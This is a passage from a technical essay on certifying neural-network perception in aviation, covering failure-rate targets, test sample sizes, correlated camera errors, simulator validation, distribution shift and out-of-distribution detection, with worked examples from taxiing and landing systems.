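Kaindl and Kramer suggest treating changes in operating conditions the way engineers treat changes in temperature, which also affect how often hardware fails. The comparison is only partly useful, because engineers know to test electronics for heat and vibration, but nobody has a complete list of the visual conditions that might cause a network to make errors. Pai accepts a related limit, that the failure probability stays constant only while the distribution of inputs does.

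The dispute affects the fault tree, the diagram safety engineers use to calculate how component failures combine into a hazard. Recommended practice allows failure rates only for hardware. Pai adds the network's insufficient performance to the tree as another event with a probability, and acknowledges that this departs from convention. Pai defends this on the grounds that the tree only sets a target for the network. Because successive pictures are not independent, Pai requires the developer to verify the finished component on realistic, correlated data. For the corridor, that means flying complete approaches, as the coverage statement already requires.

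A deterministic network has a failure rate, but the rate depends on the conditions in which the network is used. An official who accepts the rate should not multiply it by the rate of an identical backup, or apply it to a new airport without new evidence.

### A number for the aircraft and none for its software

An authority can accept a probability for how a whole system performs while refusing one for the software inside it. The FAA lets applicants use tests, analysis or comparable service experience to show that equipment works properly in its approved conditions. The developer of a conventional autopilot can therefore report how often gusts and sensor errors push the aircraft off its path. Separately, the developer shows that the autopilot's code meets DO-178C. Regulators have accepted simulated landings as evidence on largely the same basis.

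The arrangement works because the simulations test whether the control design copes with the weather, while the development process supports the belief that the code implements the design. The count of corridor exits, however, includes both those caused by a gust too strong for any controller and those caused by a network misreading glare. The performance figure therefore includes failures of the learned software, for which the software standard accepts no figure.

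DO-178C cannot easily cover failures that come from a neural network's weights. Engineers can apply it to the program that multiplies the weights by the network's inputs and show that the program does this correctly. But no written requirement explains why a particular weight has its value, so a network can still steer the aircraft into a hill even when its arithmetic is correct.

The wording of a claim can determine how an official treats it. "The network fails at most once in a thousand approaches" looks like a software failure rate, which earns no credit under DO-178C. "The aircraft, flown by this network under these conditions, leaves the corridor at most once in a thousand approaches" describes system performance, which the official can consider. The second version is also more accurate, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence about design faults in the network.

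### EASA's attempt to connect them

EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning starts from the traditional position that only hardware fails at random and that nobody quantifies the reliability of software as such, but it makes an exception for learned components. Where the safety assessment has to be quantitative, the developer's performance measurements should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each of the component's failure modes.

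In the method the paper outlines, the developer lists the ways the component can fail and chooses an error measure that reflects the hazard. For the corridor, the error in estimated height near the ground would be more useful than an average over all pictures. The developer converts the measured error into a failure probability, adding a margin for how much worse the network may do on unseen data. The developer then works out how the surrounding software changes that probability. If the margin is too large to be useful, the developer has to constrain the training more tightly or change the system's design.

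EASA also asks developers to look for regions where errors cluster. Developers who rely on redundant components should check that the components' errors are uncorrelated, a check that two identical networks would fail.

Within a neural network, EASA still separates errors handled by calculation from errors handled by rigorous development. The safety calculation must allow for randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. Learning assurance, EASA's programme of checks on data and training, deals with gaps in what the network has learned, such as those left by training data without a low sun. But a count of failed approaches includes both kinds of error, so the developer would need to investigate each failure to tell them apart.

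A footnote in the paper describes relating probability in machine learning to probability in safety analysis as "challenging" and in need of more investigation. EASA also will not initially accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which normally correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. The paper covers only systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, so it does not cover an approach flown with nobody at the controls.

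Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) dates to June 2026, extends the scope to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and to operations where no human is present. Separately, EASA is consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that these would initially limit criticality and prevent safety-related systems from learning in service. Freezing the network keeps 1(x) fixed, but Pr(x) can still change.

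In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA calls for a "clear link" between the evidence for an AI system and the safety assessment. It suggests that officials ask applicants how they made that link. The corridor developer would have to explain how 13,809 clean approaches become a failure probability in the assessment, and would be wise to get the authority's agreement before flying them.

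## Setting a failure target and counting the evidence it takes

An authority willing to accept a failure probability still has to decide what probability to require. The severity tables set a limit for a whole aircraft function, such as warning the crew, and a neural network is only one part of that function, so someone has to work out the network's share of the limit, turn it into a quantity that testers can measure, and calculate how many tests are needed. Pai does this for the No Entry sign detector described earlier, starting from the hazard and working down to the network, whereas Kaindl and Kramer start from a network's measured errors.

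### From a hazard to a miss rate

The detector is part of an emergency braking function whose warning to the crew is allowed to malfunction once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai's fault tree starts from that malfunction and branches into its possible causes: a fault in the warning display, a hardware failure elsewhere, or a fault in the controller that triggers the alert. The controller can go wrong if it receives wrong input from the learned component. Pai also corrects an earlier analysis that treated a missing alert as if the alerting system had stopped working, since a network can overlook a sign while all the equipment is working.

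One failure in 1,000 hours is 4 × 10⁻³ failures per four-hour flight. The tree allocates a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to the learned component. An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure. The component is therefore allowed to miss a sign in one of every 5,000 taxi operations (2 × 10⁻⁴).

The stopping distance limits how many pictures the network gets. The network has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the top taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes twelve pictures.

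If the network detects the sign in at least six of the twelve, in any order, the system confirms it. Seven misses therefore lose the sign. Suppose that each picture has the same probability p of a miss and that the misses are independent. Then

P(missed sign) = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) p^i (1 − p)^(12−i)

This equals the target when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per picture, which makes the sum 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The earlier analysis used a rougher formula, allowed a miss rate of 0.19, and required five detections for confirmation. Under Pai's formula, that combination would lose 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

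The calculation covers only missed signs. Accepting five detections instead of six makes misses rarer, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

A tester can only estimate the miss rate, so Pai sets a tolerance of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of test pictures. It limits how far the average of n independent measurements is likely to stray from the true value, whatever their distribution:

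n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerance and δ is the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the tester needs 26,393 independent pictures. If the network misses a tenth of them, its true miss rate is at most 0.112 with 99.9% confidence, and at that rate the vote would lose about one sign in 9,500. Pai calls the sample size pessimistic and suggests using the normal approximation instead, which would need roughly 6,800 pictures.

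A limit of one failure in 1,000 hours allows one missed picture in ten only because of the vote.

### When the pictures fail together

The twelve pictures are not independent, because they show the same sign in the same light through the same lens, about a tenth of a second apart. To see how much this matters, suppose the pictures fall into blocks, and the network either detects the sign in every picture of a block or misses it in all of them. The miss rate per picture stays at 0.1.

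| How the misses come | Chance of losing the sign | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Singly | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| In pairs | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 6 |
| In threes | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 19 |
| In sixes | 0.01 | 50 |
| All twelve together | 0.1 | 500 |

Even if misses only come in pairs, the system's failure rate is six times its target. If all twelve pictures fail together, voting doesn't help and the system misses one sign in ten. A test that scores pictures one at a time would give all five networks the same score, because each misses the same share of pictures.

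A much rarer shared cause can also push the failure rate past the target. If misses are independent, the vote's failures use up a quarter of the allowance. A smear or reflection that spoiled all twelve pictures in one of every 6,700 operations would use up the rest. It would raise the average miss rate by about 0.00015, which is one-eightieth of the picture test's tolerance.

Pai insists on verifying the finished component with correlated pictures, which should expose the problem. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the target "by construction", because random misses lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. This is less convincing, because clustered misses lie between those extremes too, and most of the values in the table exceed the target. The limit of 0.1 per picture is a reasonable design goal, but meeting it doesn't show that the system meets the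 limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per operation. Pai states the per-operation limit as a separate requirement, and it needs its own test.

Such a test may require less work than it appears to. If independent pictures have to come from different encounters with a sign, collecting 26,393 pictures takes 26,393 encounters. By the zero-failure formula, 34,536 encounters without a missed sign would demonstrate the limit directly at 99.9% confidence, with no assumption about how the twelve pictures relate to one another. The developer should plan for more, because a network that misses 5 signs in 100,000 would probably miss one or two in that many encounters. Allowing for seven missed signs raises the number to about 98,000.

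### How long a camera network stays wrong

The *VLS Project Report* by Daedalean and the FAA contains measurements from a system much more like the corridor controller. A network receives six pictures of a runway each second and estimates six numbers from each picture, such as the tilt of the runway and the vanishing point of its edges. Ordinary software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position.

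To find out how long an error lasts, the project compared errors at different delays along real approaches. If ρ(t) is the correlation between errors t frames apart, the integrated correlation time is

τ = 1 + 2 Σ ρ(t)

in frames, with the sum taken up to a cut-off beyond which the estimates are mostly noise. Roughly, one needs τ frames to get the information of one independent frame. Averaged over the approaches in the training set, τ came to 2.72 seconds for the quickest of the five quantities reported and 3.52 seconds for the slowest, or between 16 and 21 frames. On a single approach outside the training set, at Buochs in Switzerland, individual quantities ranged from 0.6 to 6 seconds.

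A two-minute approach at six frames a second produces 720 pictures, but with correlation times like these, they contain only 34 to 44 independent errors. Pai's detector is a different network with a different task, but if its errors stayed correlated for as long, its twelve pictures in 1.2 seconds would provide little more evidence than a single picture of the sign.

Correlation also weakens guarantees based on the number of frames. The Daedalean / FAA report gives the example of a test set of a million pictures, which would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view. If the errors last about three seconds, those hours contain some 50,000 independent errors, and the margins around the average error should be four or five times wider than the formula gives. Filming at 30 frames a second would produce a million pictures in nine hours, but with less variety, as the report points out.

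Engineers usually filter a noisy sensor's output. The landing system uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's position from its recent motion and blends the prediction with each new estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In the project's simulations of a straight approach and a curved one, run 20 times each, the unfiltered position estimates were very noisy, especially on the curved approach. A two-second moving average reduced the noise but left some outliers. The Kalman filter reduced the noise sharply and left no large outliers.

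However, the simulation drew an independent error for every frame, as the filter assumes, although the measurements show that errors are correlated between frames. A plain average of twelve frames over two seconds would shrink independent errors by 71%. If the correlation fades exponentially with a correlation time of three seconds, the same average shrinks the errors by only 18%. A filter that treats lasting errors as independent will also tend to report too little uncertainty, because it counts each repetition of an error as new evidence. The report recommends investigating where the correlation comes from and including it in the analysis, or using filters designed for correlated errors.

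A separate calculation in the report covers a second network, which finds the runway in the full picture. The system drops the runway after a set number of consecutive misses. With a miss rate of 0.1 and independent frames, the chance of losing the runway during five minutes is 0.016 if the limit is five misses and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it is ten. This 100,000-fold improvement depends on the frames being independent. Ten frames last only 1.7 seconds, so a three-second run of misses would exceed either limit. According to the report, a complete assessment would have to include correlations here as well.

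For the corridor, this is another reason to count whole approaches. At 90 knots, the aircraft travels about 140 metres during a three-second error.

### One failure in a billion hours

Counting whole approaches works well for a target of one in a thousand, but the corridor may need a far lower target. Daedalean and the FAA classify wrong guidance that nobody notices as major when a pilot is flying in clear daylight, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the path. On a fully autonomous landing they classify it as catastrophic, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. In the FAA's table for large aircraft, those classes correspond to about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA is already researching the catastrophic case, for example in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). DAL A is the highest assurance level.

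For a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence becomes e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, where T is the number of hours without a failure, so

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ

For λ = 10⁻⁹, T is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 342 years to accumulate those hours. If one failure occurred during that time, the required total would rise to 4.7 billion hours.

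Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no refinement of testing would close this gap. Their example is a program with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines. Like Pai, they treat software failures as random only because the inputs are random.

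Butler and Finelli then consider reliability growth models, which predict the next failure rate from the history of earlier bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. The mission requires a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Extending the trend, they calculate that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last of these would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The method would fail even if the model were perfectly accurate, because the bugs that matter appear too rarely to be found in a practical amount of time.

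Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a broader review of testing, reliability growth models, redundancy and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that each could support claims only up to a certain level of dependability. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often still fell several orders of magnitude short of the target. An authority could then keep the system out of service, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding target, at least for the first years of operation. The last option would make the decision a political one about acceptable risk.

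The two papers differ in how they treat probability. Butler and Finelli end with an unattractive choice between relaxing the target and giving up on measuring it. Littlewood and Strigini want to keep the calculation even when the result is unwelcome. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complain that people had cited arguments like theirs to defend DO-178B, on the grounds that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the standard must be right not to require a demonstration. They see finding out that confidence is limited as a benefit of the method. They also deny having set a fixed limit at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, although later papers often reported that they had. How far testing can go depends on the system and the money available.

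Reliability targets have meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ each time it had to act. Twenty years later, the design for the proposed UK EPR reactor called for 10⁻⁹. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its top integrity level, but another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

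### Adding evidence from before the test

The figure of 3 billion hours is based on the assumption that the assessor knows nothing about the system beforehand. In practice, the assessor knows how the developer built it, what the reviews found and how similar systems have performed. The assessor can use Bayes' rule to combine this knowledge with the test results, but this requires a full prior, which is a probability distribution over every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one.

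Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a single statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim.

Suppose the claim is a rate of at most 10⁻⁹. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻¹⁰, the worst rate in the good range. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻⁹, where a bad system is most likely to survive the test. After T hours without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

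0.9 e^(−T/10¹⁰) / (0.9 e^(−T/10¹⁰) + 0.1 e^(−T/10⁹))

This reaches 95% when T is about 830 million hours. The prior shortens the test by a factor of 3.6, but the test is still impossible to run, and it would only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%.

The same saving is useful at a modest target, where a developer could nearly run the full test anyway. If the assessor is 90% confident that the corridor controller fails at most once in 10,000 approaches, the developer needs 830 failure-free approaches instead of 2,995 to support the limit of one failure in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

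The added assumption is the 90%, and it is hard to say what could justify it for a rate of 10⁻¹⁰. Good development practice suggests that a program may be free of relevant faults, but not that it has any particular failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini find little hard data on how well the practices work. For instance, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Strigini (2025) added in a talk that writing such arguments out formally can expose an outlandish claim. A similar claim may then hold up, usually after the claimant has made it more modest and found some of the missing evidence.

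### Adding another channel

Redundancy appears to reduce the required testing much more. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, with a voter that follows the majority. Each version fails once in a million executions, a rate that testers can measure. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, the system then fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without assuming independence, the same measurements are consistent with any probability from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

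Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Such an experiment can refute independence only when shared failures are common enough to observe. Suppose a system runs three versions and fails when any two fail together. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Confirming independence at the level of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

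*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a more promising arrangement, which pairs a complex channel that has a measured failure probability with a channel simple enough that it might be perfect. Perfect here means that it never fails in the stated use. Both channels can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect, so the assessor multiplies the complex channel's failure probability by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The assessor doesn't need to know whether the same inputs are difficult for both channels, because a perfect channel has no difficult inputs.

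In the corridor, the simple channel could be a monitor that compares the aircraft's position with the corridor's edges and orders a climb when it gets too close. If sampling limits the network to one exit in 100,000 approaches, and the assessor sees a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the product is 10⁻⁷. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would require the assessor's doubt to be no more than one in 10,000, which is a demanding standard even for a short program. The multiplication also assumes that the assessor's doubts about the two channels are unrelated. A monitor that took its position from the same camera would violate that assumption, because the smear that corrupted the network's input would also corrupt the monitor's.

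### Making rare failures common

Developers can also run tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli considered this in 1993, assuming a tenth of a second per test input. At that speed, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to demonstrate their target, but a flight control system, which receives at least ten inputs a second, would still need over a million years. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that very extensive testing on emulators is now feasible. They say the doubt is then about the test equipment and the oracle, the program that decides whether each result was correct.

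Importance sampling, a statistical method, can also reduce the number of runs. The developer simulates dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and gives each such run a correspondingly smaller weight. Suppose the network can leave the corridor only in a kind of gust that affects one approach in a million. If 2,995 runs in such gusts produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate in those gusts is at most one in a thousand, and the overall rate at most 10⁻⁹. This also assumes that the gusts really are that rare and that the network stays in the corridor in all other weather. Checking the second assumption by sampling again takes 3 billion runs.

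Splitting copies simulated flight paths that move towards the edge instead of changing the weather. Whenever a simulated aircraft drifts a set distance towards the edge, the computer copies the run and continues each copy with different gusts. If the drift to the edge is divided into nine stages, and an aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of completing each, the probability of reaching the edge is 10⁻⁹. A thousand runs at each stage, 9,000 in all, would in ideal conditions estimate that probability with a standard error of about 30% of its value.

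Splitting depends on failures that give some warning, so it suits an autopilot that a series of gusts gradually overpowers but is less suited to a neural network. A network that flies down the centreline and then steers hard left at one pattern of glare passes through no earlier stage at which the method could have copied the run. The 9,000 runs might never include that glare, and the estimate would still look precise.

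### What sampling alone can reach

Assume one approach per flight hour, and assume that the corridor may use the whole allowance for its severity class. At 95% confidence, with no exits, the developer needs:

| Severity of an exit | Target | Clean approaches | Time spent on approach | Time on 1,000 simulators at ten times real speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 100 hours | 36 seconds |
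| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10,000 hours | 1 hour |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1 million hours | 4 days |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100 million hours | 14 months |

If the network gets only a tenth of the allowance, as in Pai's fault tree, every count rises tenfold.

Real flying can supply the evidence for the minor target, since one aircraft making 20 approaches a day would finish in five months. The same aircraft would need 41 years for the major target, so that evidence has to come from simulation or from a large fleet already in service. Simulation can easily supply it, provided the developer has separate grounds for trusting the simulator.

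Demonstrating the other two targets takes more than the computing time implied by the last column. The 3.6 trillion camera images needed for the catastrophic row would be expensive but conceivable. But a claim of 10⁻⁹ also requires that the simulator leave out no cause of failure that would occur even once in a hundred million real approaches, and no programme of real flights is large enough to check that. The same objection applies at 10⁻⁷, below which Butler and Finelli considered measurement by testing impractical. Sampling alone can therefore support a claim of about 10⁻⁵ for an autonomous corridor controller. The remaining factor of 10,000 needed to reach 10⁻⁹ has to come from another source, such as a monitor simple enough to verify or a proof about the closed loop.

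## Checking the sampling distribution and the simulator

The developer's 13,809 clean approaches support a claim about further approaches from the same distribution, flown in the same simulator. If the developer took the winds from summer records, the claim covers summer winds. Worst-case proofs and coverage statements both depend on a model, but a coverage statement also depends on how often each condition occurs.

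In a closed loop, the distribution also depends on the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats a boundary calibrated on one controller's runs as valid only for that controller. After an update, the method widens the boundary by a margin that accounts for how far the new controller's paths could differ from the old ones. A developer who retrains the corridor network needs either such a margin or new runs.

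An assessor must find out which conditions the aircraft may meet, whether the data cover them in the right proportions, and whether simulated flights resemble real ones. Some mismatch will remain, so the assessor also needs to know how much it could affect the safety claim and whether anyone would notice if conditions changed in service.

### Which conditions the data cover

The operational domain is the set of conditions under which the system may be used. A description such as "daylight approaches in good weather" is too vague to sample from. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) is the full report on the landing system that Daedalean and the FAA studied. It breaks the domain into parameters, including the aircraft's position relative to the runway, the height and direction of the sun, the weather, the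 season, the runway's dimensions and the kind of ground around it. The FAA's 2026 study of a runway alignment network also discusses foreseeable operating conditions as part of its safety argument.

Once the parameters are listed, an auditor can look for gaps in the data. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of each position parameter into ten equal intervals, which gave 1,000 cells. About 700 contained at least one training or validation picture. The empty cells corresponded to approaches that are dangerous to fly. For example, the data had few pictures from aircraft that were both on a steep approach and far off to one side, or close to the runway at a large angle to it.

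The 70% coverage figure depends on the size of the cells. With one interval per parameter, there is a single cell and coverage is 100%, while finer divisions make full coverage harder. A cell also counts as covered whether it contains one picture or a thousand. The method quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added. Ten intervals for each of the aircraft's twelve state variables would make a trillion cells, and 13,809 approaches could start in at most one in 72 million of them.

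Some gaps in the data matter less than others. Balduzzi and colleagues had little data with the sun more than 70 degrees above the horizon, but this did not worry them because a higher sun affects the camera much as it does at 70 degrees. They did want more pictures taken in bad weather and over desert, and more of runways wider than 50 metres, and they concluded that the data were not complete enough.

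EASA calls data complete if they cover the whole operational domain, and representative if they also match how often each condition will occur in service. Balduzzi and colleagues call representativeness a stronger requirement. Most of their pictures came from near the centreline on approaches of 3.5 to 4.5 degrees, which they welcomed because most real approaches look like that.

The two aims conflict in a finite data set. A sample in realistic proportions will contain few or no dangerous approaches, while one that fills every cell equally will make them far too common. The developer needs realistic proportions to estimate ε, and extra runs in the rare cells to find out what happens there. The realistic proportions have to be based on sources such as weather records and airport timetables or, for collision avoidance, models of how aircraft encounter each other.

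Balduzzi and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with altered or synthetic pictures, though these may differ from real ones. An assessor should also ask which data the developer excluded. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their example performance guarantees because the network's errors there were noticeably biased, probably for lack of training data. They disclose this, and it does no harm in an illustration, but a certification claim would also have to exclude that runway from the operational domain.

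### Comparing the simulator with real flights

An inaccurate simulator can make a good controller fail or a bad one pass. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on simulated driving tests, results for the same driver-assistance system can differ between simulators, and between simulation and the road. Running the corridor network in a second simulator is therefore an easy way to find errors. Agreement between the two is only weak evidence that they are right, since both may leave out the same thing.

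Engineers can test the simulator by flying real approaches, reproducing their starting positions and winds in the simulator, and comparing the paths. Flights that the developer used to tune the simulator cannot also be used to test it. The Daedalean and FAA project found an unexpected problem in only two flights with eighteen approaches. The guidance on the second flight was slightly off because the runway database contained incorrect data. A simulator that built its runways from the same database would not have revealed the error.

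Real flights are much less useful for confirming the small probabilities in the claim. Suppose the developer compares the largest deviation on each real approach with the simulated distribution. Under the standard inequality, matching the two distributions to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 1.8 million real approaches. With 300 approaches, the margin is about eight percentage points. Checking the claim directly by counting exits on real flights would take only 2,995 approaches, so a developer with enough flights to validate the simulator this precisely could check the claim without it. In practice, the developer has to check the simulator's parts separately, comparing the aircraft's response to gusts, the camera's errors and the wind statistics with measurements.

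Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure a gap of this kind step by step. They compare the next state predicted by simple equations with the average next state in a detailed simulator, and bound the difference for every state and command. The controller then has to allow for that difference. With an earlier version of the method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, 44 of 1,000 simulated runs of a small wheeled robot ended in a collision. The new bound still concerns the gap between the equations and the simulator, and they assume the simulator is close to reality. For the corridor, the equations would have to be compared with real flights instead.

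The simulation must include people if the safety argument relies on them. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a software function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move unprompted, but it had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms the fault would set off. The crews of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced those alarms before the crashes that killed 346 people.

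A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed four seconds. Reclassifying the failure as catastrophic would have cut the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10,000 and ruled out relying on a single sensor. The assessment would still have been wrong even with an accurate failure rate for the sensor. The corridor claim has the same weakness if its target assumes an attentive pilot.

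### A taxiing network in good and bad light

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, uses camera pictures to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway and which way it is pointing. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated the probability that an aircraft steered by TaxiNet would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction. They ran the network on 11,108 images instead of simulating pictures, and made a table of how often it mistook each position or heading for another. They then used the table in place of both the camera and the network in a simple model of the moving aircraft, and a standard program computed the probabilities from that model.

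TaxiNet's errors can compound in the closed loop. When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classifies it as pointing left 30% of the time, and the controller usually responds by turning right. Once the aircraft is pointing right, TaxiNet classifies this correctly only 52% of the time and classifies it as pointing left 11% of the time. The controller may then turn right again, past the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the published probabilities gives about a 1% chance that an aircraft starting straight on the centreline exceeds this limit after two successive decisions.

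That figure assumes that errors at different decisions are independent. If TaxiNet repeated its first heading estimate at the second decision, as it might when a shadow persists, the chance would be about 10%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also state that they assume the images are representative and their distribution does not change over time. They calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but these intervals cover only sampling error, and within two hours they could calculate them only for horizons of up to four steps.

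Changing the light is enough to break the assumption of a fixed distribution. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate TaxiNet tables for bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and 44 as showing the aircraft pointing to one side. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. A single table averaged over both conditions would be inaccurate for each, and the probability of leaving the taxiway calculated from it would depend on how many dark images the developer had collected.

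### How much coverage a shift can cost

If the developer can limit how far the real distribution differs from the sampled one, the claim survives in a weaker form. A common measure is total variation, written τ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If real aircraft meet a condition on one approach in a hundred that the simulator never produces, and the simulator is otherwise perfect, τ is 0.01. In the worst case every one of those approaches fails, so

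real coverage ≥ 1 − ε − τ

For the corridor claim, with ε = 0.001, this gives:

| Shift τ | Guaranteed coverage | Exits allowed in 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 200 |
| 0.01 | 98.9% | 1,100 |
| 0.15 | 84.9% | 15,100 |

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) applied this rule to a simulated quadcopter with a neural network controller and twelve state variables. They built a reachable set with 95% coverage. The guarantee falls to 80% if τ may reach 0.15 and to 70% if it may reach 0.25. They multiplied the variance of the noise by 1.8 in one test and 2.2 in another, which produced shifts just under those limits. The calibrated error bound held on 88.6% and 80.5% of runs, above the guaranteed levels but well below 95%. The reachable set still contained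 every test run because other steps in its construction had made it too large.

For an unstable oscillator, Hashemi and colleagues built a reachable set meant to contain 77% of runs, without allowing for distribution shift. Under noisier conditions, it contained only 56.5%. A set that allowed for a shift of 0.225 contained 95.9%.

τ is hard to know. Hashemi and colleagues could estimate it from 300,000 runs because their "real" system was another simulation. An engineer with data from 300,000 real approaches could count the exits directly. Without that data, the engineer has to judge τ, and for the corridor must be very confident in that judgement, because a shift of 0.001 doubles the permitted failures.

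Total variation also ignores how unfamiliar the new conditions are, so a gust slightly stronger than any in the sample counts as much as a hurricane. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the conditions have moved. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use it to adjust the failure threshold that sampled runs must meet. Their system switches to a certified backup controller when needed. They tested the method on models including a racing car and a fighter jet. Someone still has to choose how large a shift to allow for.

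Another approach is to calibrate a quantity that the shift hardly affects. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit a model that predicts a system's path from its starting state and commands, and calibrate only the prediction error. On a system with five state variables and a 95% coverage target, they compared the resulting set with two sets calibrated on the states themselves. When both the starting states and the controller changed, those two sets covered 66.7% and 11.3% of runs, while the set calibrated on prediction error still covered essentially all of them.

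The more reliable set had about six times the volume. It also depends on the noise staying the same, so it can't be relied on if the aircraft moves to a windier airport. Finally, it allows for every permitted command at every step, which works over the quarter of a second in the experiment, but over a two-minute approach would include steering straight out of the corridor.

### Noticing when conditions change

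Once the aircraft is in service, an out-of-distribution detector can check whether each picture resembles the data used to support the claim. Cima and colleagues call this match an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. The landing system that Balduzzi and colleagues describe scores each picture using the network's estimate of its uncertainty, and rejects the picture if the score is above a threshold. At the chosen threshold, the detector accepted 96.4% of valid runway pictures, and 98.6% of all the pictures it accepted were valid. With a looser threshold, these figures were 99.1% and 87.6%.

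Even at the stricter setting, the system would reject about 43 good pictures in a corridor approach of 1,200. It therefore can't abort the landing at every alarm, and needs a rule such as aborting after several in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled a rule like this for TaxiNet, using a check on the network's internal values. 82% of the images passed the check. Heading accuracy was 76% on those images and 70% overall, so the check removed some errors but left many. The landing system's false alarms came when the runway was very far away, hard to see or very close, and losing guidance close to the runway is dangerous.

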